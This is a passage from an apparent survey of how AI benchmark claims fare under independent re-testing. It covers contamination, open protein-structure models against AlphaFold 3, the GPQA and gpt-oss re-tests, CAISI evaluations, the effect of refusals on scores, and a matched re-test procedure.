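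The filter catches copies but misses most paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for passages that set the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces set. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these passages. Filtering had also missed some exact copies. One of Olmo's training sets contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic test on which Olmo's developers reported scores. The developers have since fixed this.

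It is debatable whether all of this counts as contamination. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and a programmer who has written one before has learned something useful. Spiesberger and colleagues answer that the benefit is mostly confined to the benchmark, since in their tests such gains mostly did not carry over to related ones. When they added reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, to other training data at a rate of 4 in 10,000, scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. However, the related test for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it, so it might not have revealed a real improvement. They had also found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the training data they searched, so although such a leak could raise scores, they had no evidence that one had raised Olmo 3's published score.

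## Open protein-structure models measured against AlphaFold 3

Every public protein structure has a release date, so developers have a simple way to guard against test material leaking into training. Many train only on structures released by the end of September 2021, though this does not remove the other distortions. Since 2024 several teams have claimed that their models match or beat AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs released that year. Outsiders have re-tested many of these claims, with mixed results.

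### What the models predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 3 and its rivals take the sequences of two or more molecules and predict the position of every atom when the molecules bind. Testers compare the prediction with a structure measured in a laboratory.

Most of these models also receive a sequence alignment, a table that lines up a protein with its relatives from other species. Two positions that tend to change together across species probably touch in the folded structure. Antibody complexes are a hard test because this clue is missing between an antibody and its antigen, the molecule it recognises. They also matter commercially, because many drugs are antibodies.

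The models build structures partly at random. Each random seed usually produces five samples, and the model gives each a confidence score. Its official answer is the sample with the highest score, which may not be the most accurate one.

Testers often score the prediction with DockQ, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines measures of how far the predicted atoms are from their true positions with the share of true contacts between the molecules that the prediction recovers. A score of at least 0.23 counts as acceptable, 0.49 as medium and 0.80 as high quality. "Success" usually means 0.23 or more.

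Suppose a model draws 25 samples for one complex, and its most confident sample scores 0.10 while another scores 0.70. The model fails under the usual rule, which counts only the most confident sample, but succeeds under the "oracle" rule, which uses the measured structure to pick the best one. Oracle scores show what a model can produce, but a biologist who doesn't yet know the structure can't pick the best sample this way.

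### Boltz-1 and Chai-1

Boltz-1, an open model from MIT, was one of the first reported to match the accuracy of AlphaFold 3. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared it with AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1, another new model, on 541 recent structures and 66 from CASP15, a community prediction contest. All three models received the same alignments and produced five samples per structure. AlphaFold 3 was slightly ahead on several measures, but for proteins binding to proteins or to small molecules, the differences were within the confidence intervals.

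This comparison was careful by the field's standards, but it averaged results over a broad mix of proteins, RNA, DNA and small molecules.

Fromm, Ludaic and Elofsson (2026) tested only antibodies in *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes*. They collected 110 complexes released after the training cutoff, none closely matching older structures in sequence, and drew 200 samples per complex from each model (40 seeds with five samples each). AlphaFold 3's most confident samples had an average DockQ of 0.37, compared with about 0.14 for Boltz-1 and Chai-1.

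In *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches*, Yin, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2026) ran the same three models with 20 seeds on three groups of complexes. The groups were 80 complexes of antibodies with proteins, 41 of antibodies with short protein fragments, and 25 of T-cell receptors, immune proteins that recognise fragments on the surface of cells. AlphaFold 3 was generally ahead in all three groups. Its top prediction was of medium or high quality for 46% of the complexes of antibodies with proteins.

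Yin and colleagues also tested five models on a T-cell receptor that binds in a highly unusual way. They generated 100 samples with each model, and only AlphaFold 3 produced any accurate structure. Its highest-ranked accurate sample was third by confidence, so all five models failed under the usual rule of scoring only the top-ranked sample.

The task, the number of targets or the number of seeds could explain why these tests disagree with the first one. Extra seeds widen the gap, but Fromm and colleagues already found one with a single sample per complex, measuring 0.29 for AlphaFold 3 and about 0.12 for the other two. The small number of targets doesn't explain the gap either. Given those averages and a scale from 0 to 1, the standard error of the 0.23-point gap cannot exceed 0.057 if the models' results are treated as independent, so the gap is at least four standard errors wide.

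The remaining possible explanation is the task. If one structure in twenty were an antibody complex and Boltz-1 succeeded 30 percentage points less often on those, its overall success rate would drop by only 1.5 points. Boltz's developers also found a gap to AlphaFold 3 on antibodies. In *Boltz-2*, Passaro, Corso and colleagues (2025) reported that the new version narrowed this gap on their own benchmark but did not close it. On a broad mix of structures, they placed Boltz-2 only slightly behind. The original claim was therefore roughly right for the average structure but wrong for antibodies.

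In the re-test, Fromm and colleagues gave Boltz-1 the same alignments as AlphaFold 3 but used a different server's alignments for Chai-1. The comparison with AlphaFold 3 is therefore better matched for Boltz-1 than for Chai-1.

### Tamarind Bio's test

In 2026 three more open models were released with claims that they beat AlphaFold 3, this time on antibodies as well. Protenix-v2 is part of a series that ByteDance began as a reproduction of AlphaFold 3. ESMFold2 adds a large language model trained on protein sequences. OpenDDE, from Aureka AI Research, has a wider main component than AlphaFold 3, and antibody structures made up to 13% of its examples late in training.

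In *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*, Tamarind Bio, which sells online access to such models, says it was initially sceptical of their developers' claims because many earlier models had done worse in independent tests than reported. The company ran the new models on the antibody complexes in FoldBench, a public benchmark, and on a stricter set of antibody complexes named after Elofsson and Fromm. It concluded that most of the claims were correct.

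| Model | FoldBench success | Stricter set success |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 (published figures) | 47.9% | 60.9% |
| Protenix-v2 | 67.1% | 58.2% |
| ESMFold2 | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| OpenDDE | 76.1% | 64.5% |
| OpenDDE, antibody version | not given | 68.2% |

Tamarind Bio has a commercial interest in the models it offers, but it reported the one result that went against that interest. The larger problem is that it copied AlphaFold 3's scores, in the first row, from earlier publications. It ran the new models with the same inputs and setup, so they can be compared with each other under matched conditions, but not with AlphaFold 3.

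In the copied scores, all three newer models did 6 to 12 points worse on the stricter set than on FoldBench, as one would expect, but AlphaFold 3 did 13 points better. It may be better suited to the complexes in the stricter set, but its two scores may also come from runs with different settings.

A new model run with many seeds could easily beat an AlphaFold 3 score from a run with few because of the difference in seeds alone. In tests by Yin and colleagues, AlphaFold 3's top answer was of medium or high quality for about 38% of antibody–protein complexes with one seed and 60% with 200. Tamarind Bio gives no seed counts for any model.

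Chance also matters, mainly on the stricter set. All five percentages there correspond to whole numbers out of 110, the size of Fromm and colleagues' set. OpenDDE's antibody version solved 75 complexes and AlphaFold 3 solved 67. If the two results are treated as independent, that 7.3-point lead has a standard error of 6.4 points. Comparing the models complex by complex would reduce the error, but the 95% confidence interval would exclude zero only if there were no more than about 16 complexes that one model solved and the other didn't. The other differences from AlphaFold 3 are smaller. Protenix-v2, the apparent exception, is behind by three complexes.

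The leads of 19 to 28 points on FoldBench are too large to be due to chance. They are at least three standard errors even if each of the benchmark's 113 complexes counts only once. But none of the four percentages corresponds to a whole number of the 172 antibody–antigen interfaces that Tamarind Bio lists. Either some targets are missing or the scores are another kind of average, so the copied AlphaFold 3 figure may have been calculated differently.

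### Running AlphaFold 3 again

In September 2026, Jang, Kim and Ahn of the Korean university KAIST ran the missing comparison in *Co-Folding with a Soup of Representations*. They ran AlphaFold 3, ESMFold2, OpenDDE and the older Protenix-v1 with the same alignments, using five seeds and five samples per seed. They scored only targets for which all four models produced a prediction: 170 interfaces from FoldBench, and 155 groups of similar interfaces from ARK-AB, a newer benchmark compiled by OpenDDE's developers. The table gives each model's success rate for its most confident sample and its average success rate over all 25 samples.

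| Model | FoldBench, top sample | FoldBench, average sample | ARK-AB, top sample | ARK-AB, average sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 52.4% | 43.3% | 47.7% | 42.3% |
| Protenix-v1 | 47.6% | 42.7% | 45.9% | 42.1% |
| ESMFold2 | 52.4% | 46.7% | 48.7% | 39.9% |
| OpenDDE | 59.4% | 56.2% | 58.9% | 57.5% |

ESMFold2's 23-point lead over AlphaFold 3 on FoldBench has vanished, and its one-point lead on ARK-AB could easily be due to chance. OpenDDE's lead on FoldBench has shrunk from 28 points to 7 (an effect ratio of 0.25), which is about 1.3 standard errors. Its lead on ARK-AB is 11 points, or about 2.0 standard errors. For an average sample, OpenDDE leads by 13 points on FoldBench and 15 on ARK-AB, and both leads exceed two standard errors if the interfaces are independent. OpenDDE is probably better than AlphaFold 3 on antibodies, but by a much smaller margin than in Tamarind Bio's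 table.

The two kinds of column also show that the number of samples can change the gap between models. Picking the most confident of 25 samples adds 9 points to AlphaFold 3's FoldBench score but only 3 to OpenDDE's, so a tester who drew a single sample from each would report nearly twice the lead for OpenDDE.

By these figures, AlphaFold 3's copied score was only 4.5 points too low, and most of the change comes from the newer models' scores. OpenDDE scored 59.4% in this test and 76.1% in Tamarind Bio's. Its developers' paper, *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (Hua, Ma and colleagues, 2026), reports 70.0% on FoldBench for the most confident sample and 81.9% for the best one. In the developers' tests, using more seeds also raised the share of high-quality top answers, from roughly 28% with one seed to about 34% with a large number. Seeds, alignments,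 the choice of targets or the rule for picking a sample could each explain part of the 17-point difference between this test and Tamarind Bio's, but Tamarind Bio's short report does not give enough detail to tell which.

Jang and colleagues' paper introduces SoupFold, a method that combines the four models, so they had an interest in low scores for the separate models, which make the combination look better. But that interest would not obviously favour AlphaFold 3 over OpenDDE, and AlphaFold 3 scored higher in their test than in the published figure. The setup was also not quite the same for all four models, because three received templates (known structures of related proteins), which ESMFold2 cannot use.

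ARK-AB allows a more direct check of OpenDDE's claim. Hua and colleagues reported 66.4% for OpenDDE and 51.0% for ESMFold2, a lead of 15.4 points. In the re-test, on nearly the same complexes, the lead was 10.2 points, an effect ratio of 0.66. That is a fairly good result for a developer's benchmark re-run by outsiders.

OpenDDE matched AlphaFold 3 on ordinary protein pairs in FoldBench, where Jang and colleagues measured a success rate of 74.1% for both. It did worse on proteins bound to small molecules, a class that includes most conventional drugs, succeeding on 55.3% compared with 61.2% for AlphaFold 3. On Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of such complexes, OpenDDE succeeded on 15.6% of the cases least like the training data and AlphaFold 3 on 28.9%. Hua and colleagues write that they did not optimise OpenDDE for small molecules. Tamarind Bio's opening claim that AlphaFold 3 "is no longer the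 best model" is therefore true at most for antibodies.

### Cutoffs, and a test without AlphaFold 3

Leakage of test structures into training data probably doesn't explain OpenDDE's advantage. Hua and colleagues say they removed everything after September 2021 from both training data and templates, following the practice of AlphaFold 3, Protenix and ESMFold2. Tamarind Bio slightly misstates the reason when it credits the stricter test set's cutoff with keeping recent structures out of training, since that also depends on developers excluding those structures. Boltz-2 was trained on structures released up to June 2023, so its training data could include part of the stricter set, which contains structures up to October 2024.

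Test complexes can still resemble the training data after a cutoff is applied. Fromm and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 did better when its training set contained a complex of similar shape, even after they had excluded close sequence matches. The correlation was weak, at most 0.32. AlphaFold 3 also succeeded on some complexes with no similar one in the training set and failed on some that had one.

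Gastegger, Foster and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft took more care over such details in *BioEmu2*, which compares their new model with Boltz-1, OpenFold3, both versions of Protenix, ESMFold2 and OpenDDE. They generated five new predictions per target with each model, scored them all with the same software, and calculated every model's results over the same list of targets. They also removed 6 targets from FoldBench and 584 from Runs N' Poses whose structures were deposited by the cutoff date but released after it.

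BioEmu2 performed about as well as the other leading open models. The team left out AlphaFold 3 for licensing reasons, so the test cannot show whether any of these models beats it. The test also used the oracle rule, which picks the best of five samples by comparing them with the measured structure. This is fair to a model without a confidence score, but it removes an advantage that AlphaFold 3 has in Jang and colleagues' results.

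Whether Protenix-v2 beats AlphaFold 3 is therefore still open. Tamarind Bio compared it with a copied AlphaFold 3 score, Gastegger and colleagues ran it but not AlphaFold 3, and Jang and colleagues ran the earlier version. Its 67.1% on FoldBench may well reflect a real gain, but none of these tests ran both models together. In July 2026 Yin and colleagues wrote that Protenix-v2 and ESMFold2 still needed independent confirmation, and Protenix-v2 still does.

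### The same seed on different hardware

Even a copied score with a known seed count would partly reflect chance. Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, ran AlphaFold 3 on several kinds of chip with the same inputs, weights, seeds and settings. He registered the plan for the main study in advance, so he could not choose the analysis after seeing the results. The study used five seeds for each of 60 complexes of a protein and a small molecule.

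AlphaFold 3 returned a different top sample in 54 of 300 predictions (18.0%) when run on two different generations of Google's TPU chips. Recompiling the program on the same TPU never changed the top sample, but recompiling it on one NVIDIA GPU changed it in 7.3% of predictions. In a later experiment on pairs of proteins, the top sample differed between a TPU and that GPU in 30% of cases, compared with 19% after recompiling on the GPU alone.

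The cause is probably the same kind of rounding error that makes language models' outputs diverge at temperature 0. The confidence scores of the two best samples typically differ by 0.0012, and moving from one TPU to the other typically shifts a score by 0.0003. When two samples are nearly tied, a small shift can reverse their ranking. Pazienza got five types of chip to agree on nearly every prediction by using 32-bit numbers in AlphaFold 3's main component together with the most precise multiplication setting. This took about 50% longer and did not make the predictions more accurate.

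Most of the swaps hardly matter, because the two candidates are usually almost the same structure. The top answer changed between right and wrong in 3.7% of predictions when only the TPU changed, and in about 10% when the seed changed. But on a small test, a few such changes can noticeably affect the score. When AlphaFold 3 picked its best answer from all five seeds, its success rate differed between platforms by up to 6.7 percentage points, or four complexes out of 60. That is nearly as large as the largest lead on Tamarind Bio's stricter set, though the effect should be smaller on a test of 110. A comparison that reuses a published AlphaFold 3 score therefore includes chance variation from the machine that produced it.

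### IsoDDE

In February Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced IsoDDE, a drug-design system it uses in its own research. The company's performance claim for IsoDDE is the largest of 2026 and the hardest to check. On 334 antibody complexes unlike those in the system's training data, the company reported 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2. On the hardest small-molecule cases in Runs N' Poses, it reported more than double AlphaFold 3's accuracy.

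Isomorphic Labs helped to build AlphaFold 3, so it should know how to run it well. Dividing one ratio by the other also implies that AlphaFold 3 made eight to nine times as many high-quality antibody predictions as Boltz-2. This agrees in direction with the independent tests, which had found AlphaFold 3 well ahead of Boltz-1.

The ratio between two models' success rates depends on the DockQ threshold used to define success. In Jang and colleagues' results on ARK-AB, OpenDDE succeeded 1.24 times as often as AlphaFold 3 at a threshold of 0.23 and 1.49 times as often at 0.80, where both models succeeded less often. IsoDDE's factor of 2.3 applies at the stricter threshold, so it can't be assumed to hold for ordinary success rates.

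Isomorphic Labs published a technical report on IsoDDE but did not release the model. Outsiders can rerun AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 on public benchmarks such as Runs N' Poses to check whether the report's baselines are fair, but they cannot test the claim that IsoDDE outperforms them without access to the model.

Hua and colleagues nevertheless say that their model, OpenDDE, reaches "IsoDDE-level" accuracy, based on the figures Isomorphic Labs chose to publish for IsoDDE. They acknowledge that they know little about how IsoDDE was trained or run, and their own chart of accuracy against training scale shows IsoDDE ahead. Outsiders can rerun OpenDDE to check its accuracy, but they have to take IsoDDE's figures on trust.

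## How often claims hold up, and what outsiders are able to test

Developers' own figures are often more trustworthy than the record of failed claims suggests. Epoch AI ran eight leading models, one per developer, on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. It found no significant difference between its results and the published scores for any of the models. Seven of the published scores came from the developers. Mistral had not published a score for its model, so Epoch used another tester's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

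| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by the standard error of its own score. For GPT-5, the result was (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2 = 0.55. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction would have counted as significant, but none of the eight went beyond 1.

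This test could only have caught a large exaggeration. With a typical standard error of 2.7 points, a published score has to be 5.3 points above Epoch's for the difference to be statistically significant. If a company had inflated its score by 3 points, the test would have caught it at most one time in five. Most of the standard error comes from luck in the choice of the 198 questions, and that luck cancels out here because both sides used the same questions. Comparing the answers question by question would have been more sensitive, but Epoch would have needed the individual answers behind the developers' scores.

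Six of the seven scores reported by developers were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. If each developer's score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch's, six or more of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time. The developers' scores may be slightly exaggerated, but there is no sign of gross exaggeration. Different testers can also agree on GPQA scores fairly easily, because the questions need no tools or agent software. Epoch warns that the result may not apply to other benchmarks or to the developers' other models.

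Epoch checked only the score each developer reported for its own model, not the score it gave a rival, so even exact agreement on these scores would not establish that one model beats another. The gaps between models also change from the published scores to Epoch's. Opus 4.1's lead over DeepSeek R1 shrinks from 3.4 points to 1.5, while Qwen 3's lead over Llama 4 Maverick grows from 1.3 points to 3.7. Llama 4 Maverick's GPQA score held up reasonably well, but its Chatbot Arena rank belonged to a different version of the model.

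### A failed re-test of gpt-oss that was the tester's fault

On agent benchmarks, outsiders can get a much lower score than the developer even if the developer exaggerated nothing. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a score of 62.4% for that model on SWE-bench Verified. The same model scored 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard, which used different agent software.

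*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) looked for the cause in the leaderboard's logs. The model had called a tool named `apply_patch` 860 times, but the leaderboard's software had no such tool. OpenAI had evidently trained the model to edit files with it, and had not disclosed which tools or agent software it used in its own tests.

Mavrin therefore worked out the missing tools from the model's behaviour. The steps were roughly these:

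1. Give the model tasks with no tools defined, and record which tools it tries to call anyway.
2. Ask it to list its tools, and keep only those that it also calls in practice. It named more than 170 in one group, and most of them were inventions.
3. Collect the arguments it uses for each remaining tool.
4. Define those tools and check that the model now calls them more often.

Mavrin also wrote agent software that uses OpenAI's own message format for these models instead of converting messages to a more common one. With both changes, the smaller model's scores came very close to OpenAI's figures.

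| Test of gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | Mavrin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high reasoning effort | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2–64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium effort | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3–57.7% |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium effort | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5–95.0% |

When testing the model at high effort, Mavrin restarted attempts that ran out of room for text until the model reached a final answer, which may have raised that score a little. Mavrin also attributes the larger model's 36-point gap to the agent software. The logs make this plausible, but the paper reports no new run of the larger model, and Mavrin did not measure how much the tools and the message format each contributed.

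Anyone who looked only at the leaderboard's 26% would have concluded that OpenAI's score had failed re-testing. Some of the failures that other re-testers report could have a similar cause, especially where the original developers did not disclose their full setup.

### Government re-tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, re-tests open-weight models from Chinese companies. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score and used this to rule out errors in its own setup. DeepSeek's published results put the model about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI put it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

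| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, partly private) | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% |

In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro matches or beats Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics and trails it in the other areas tested. CAISI estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks. The evaluation doesn't show that any of DeepSeek's published scores was wrong. CAISI and DeepSeek disagree mostly because they chose different benchmarks. CAISI says it fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick those on which DeepSeek did badly.

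The eight-month figure depends on how CAISI combines the benchmarks. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with this probability:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then finds the values that best fit all the results. On its scale, Opus 4.6 has 999 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, so Opus 4.6 would succeed about three-quarters of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. CAISI gives five domains equal weight. DeepSeek's model is behind in three of them (hacking, software and abstract reasoning), but a user who only wants answers to science questions would see almost no lag.

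In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined two claims about coding by the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. Z.ai had also placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's results counted against that claim. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, a gap of about three standard errors. On SWE-bench Verified, the scores were 75.3% and 87.1%. Z.ai could fairly reply that it was describing "standard coding benchmarks", which PortBench is not, and that it had compared the models at similar token use, but the SWE-bench Verified result is harder to answer.

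GLM-5.2's mathematics scores also depended on the prompt. CAISI used the wording Z.ai recommended, which favored the developer. Without it, the model's scores on those benchmarks were 5 to 10% lower, so a tester using a plain prompt would have reported weaker results.

CAISI's results have weaknesses too. It says that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, agent software and token budgets. In its evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI listed a gpt-oss model at 42.6%, while OpenAI reports over 60% for both sizes at high effort. If CAISI's agent software suits some models better than others, it distorts the comparison. Outsiders can't check PortBench, because it is kept secret to keep it out of training data. CAISI also works for a government with an interest in the outcome, though many of the claims it tests come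 from interested parties too. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, the Commerce Secretary announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". None of this makes the measurements wrong, and CAISI did credit the Chinese models where they did well.

### Why the survival counts give no failure rate

Re-tests that compare a new method with its rival have gone much worse for the claimants than Epoch's and Mavrin's checks of single scores.

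| Claim | Re-testers | How many held |
|---|---|---|
| Neural recommender methods beat simple ones | Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 1 of the 7 they could reproduce |
| New optimizers are twice as fast as AdamW | Wen, Hall and colleagues | 0 of 10, though the best kept a smaller lead |
| Neural solvers beat standard fluid solvers | McGreivy and Hakim | 3 of 10 |
| LoRA variants clearly beat plain LoRA | Lee and colleagues | 0 of 9 |
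| Mixed training beats two separate stages | The Swiss team | 0 of 5, in mathematics |
| gzip beats BERT with full training data | Opitz | 0 of 3 datasets |
| Reinforcement learning improves a small model at AIME | Tu and colleagues | 2 of 4 |
| DPO variants beat plain DPO | Li | 0 of 19, by a strict standard |
| Newer open models beat AlphaFold 3 on antibodies | Jang and colleagues | 1 of 2, probably |

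The table adds up to 7 out of 69, or about 10%, but this doesn't mean that 90% of claims are false. The rows use different standards. The optimizers, for example, would do better if any lead over AdamW counted. The 19 DPO variants, more than a quarter of the total, all come from a single study. Their results there are mostly within the range of chance, so some of them may be slightly better than DPO.

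Which claims get re-tested matters even more. People are more likely to re-test a claim that looks suspicious, and a surprising failure makes a better paper than a confirmation. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 claims are false, and that outsiders re-test 30% of the false ones and 5% of the 800 sound ones. They would find 60 failures and 40 confirmations. If they published 90% of the failures and 30% of the confirmations, readers would see 54 failures and 12 confirmations, a failure rate of 82%, when the true rate is 20%.

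The bias can also make claims look more reliable than they are. Outsiders can only re-test claims whose authors released enough material, and careful teams may release more. Claims that outsiders can't re-test, like the one for IsoDDE, aren't counted.

Surveys of a whole field avoid the bias that comes from re-testing mainly the claims that look suspicious. McGreivy and Hakim's survey of fluid solvers and Ritzert's of graph learning both found weak or outdated baselines in most papers. But a method can win a flawed comparison and still be better, so these surveys don't show how many claims would fail a re-test. There is good evidence that many claims fail in several fields where outsiders have looked. Nobody has measured the share for AI as a whole, which would require re-testing a random sample of claims.

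### What keeps outsiders from testing

The simplest obstacle to re-testing is that the developer keeps the model or its answers private. Even when the model is available, if the developer doesn't disclose the setup, a tester can lose months or wrongly conclude that the claim failed, as happened with gpt-oss.

**Models that change or disappear.** Many people use commercial models only through the developer's servers, and the developer decides how long each version stays available. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, collected 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 41.6% of the mentions, the developer had retired the model before the paper came out or would do so within two years. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that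 used it appeared after that. Wolfrath and colleagues add that a company can also change a model without renaming it, which their count could not detect.

Smaller studies have the same problem. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) names 15 models, and by August 2026 its researchers could no longer query ten of them. One of the ten, Gemma 3 12B, is an open-weight model, so a team with its own GPUs could still run it.

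**Cost.** CAISI allows each SWE-bench Verified problem a budget equivalent to 500,000 output tokens. For the 489 problems it uses, that is about 245 million tokens, or roughly $850 at DeepSeek V4 Pro's output price. Ten runs each of two models at that price would average out some of the chance variation and cost about $17,000. A company can easily afford that, but many university groups can't, and the total would be several times higher for more expensive models.

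**Limited access.** The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before its developer, Moonshot, had released the weights. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from one benchmark with 41 tasks, so this estimate is less certain than their estimates for other models.

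**Safeguards.** In June 2026, testers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could not always tell which model had answered them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that Anthropic's software screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. In Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. The API refused flagged prompts unless testers chose to have Opus 4.8 try them.

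The testing firm Vals AI published GPQA Diamond scores for both ways of handling refusals. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The difference implies that Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score. CAISI measured 90.9% for Opus 4.8 alone, so using the higher score to claim that Fable 5 beats Opus 4.8 would partly compare Opus 4.8 with itself. The lower score is a fair guide for a biologist whose questions the model refuses, but it is a poor measure of what Fable 5 knows.

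Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long computer tasks, reports separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 completed without help. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for GPT-5.5. This compares the models more cleanly, but it leaves out the roughly 35% of tasks that Fable 5 refused.

ARC Prize declined to run its private test because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Those prompts would have included the test questions, which protect against contamination only while they stay secret.

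To avoid the refusals, CAISI ran its capability tests for the GLM-5.2 report on versions of the American models with these outer safeguards switched off. This measures what the models can do more accurately, but most outsiders can't get such versions and so can't repeat the comparison.

### Claims that were true when published

Some claims were correct when they were made but fail today. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) re-tested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to how the effect changed with newer models and calculated how much of it remained by the end of September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect was left.

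By that definition, 22 of the findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight had persisted and three had become stronger. In 2023, for example, researchers found that 55% of the references ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews were fake. Recent models rarely invent references when given the same prompts. Findings about preferences lasted better, and models' tendency to favour their own writing when acting as judges had grown.

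The 44% is not a failure rate for published research. The finding about fake references may have been accurate for the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and it misleads only someone who applies it to a newer model. Queen and Zou also chose well-known findings. Many were about model weaknesses that developers had good reason to fix, and few were claims that a model beat the state of the art.

Claims to hold a record go out of date even faster. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, so the average record lasted about four weeks. The claim "model A is the state of the art" is usually out of date within months, even if it remains true that model A beat model B in March. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) makes a similar point about the sentence "Large language models achieve 68%", which turns a result for one tested system into a claim about all current ones.

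Slow publication makes this worse. According to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), the newest model named in a medical study was on average about four months old at publication in early 2023, and about 18 months old by the second quarter of 2026. In a blog post about Queen and Zou's work, Turner (2026) cites an April 2026 paper reporting that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain exam questions. The researchers had tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Their comparison may be sound for GPT-4o, but it is poor evidence about the models students were using by then.

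A newer model's better score doesn't show whether an older claim was ever true, so a re-tester has to run the original systems again. If A still beats the version of B that A's developers used, under fair conditions, the claim was sound when it was made and is now just out of date. Outsiders often can't run this test once a company has retired A or B.

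## Practices that separate real gains from artefacts

A re-test is easiest while both systems are still available. Outsiders can follow the procedure below, and so can a company before it announces a result. The example is again the invented claim that model A beats model B by 74.0% to 71.0% on 1,000 questions.

### A matched re-test, step by step

1. Write down the claim: the exact version of each model, the benchmark, the score, and the lead that would count as confirmation. Testers who settle this first can't switch to a more convenient measure after seeing the results.
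2. Reproduce B's published score before running A. If B's developers report 73% and the testers get 71%, the cause may be a bug or a missing setting, and the comparison should wait. This catches errors and weak baselines. It would have been a warning about the public leaderboard's low score for gpt-oss-120b.
3. Freeze the questions, prompts, tools, output limits and scoring code. This prevents unequal conditions, and it stops testers from repairing only the faults that hurt their favourite.
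4. Give both models the same tuning budget, and tune them on questions outside the test. B then gets a fair chance, and the search for good settings can't inflate either score.
5. Calculate the number of questions and runs in advance and stick to it. Stopping as soon as A is ahead would turn luck into a result. If exactly one model is right on 19% of the questions, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point lead takes about 1,650 questions, so 1,000 are too few.
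6. Compare the answers question by question. This reduces the effect of chance. The questions that only one model got right also produce the whole lead, so they are the best place to look for scoring faults.
7. Repeat the comparison on fresh questions, to remove the effect of leaked items and of years of tuning to one test. Both scores may fall because the new questions are harder, so the gap matters more than the scores.
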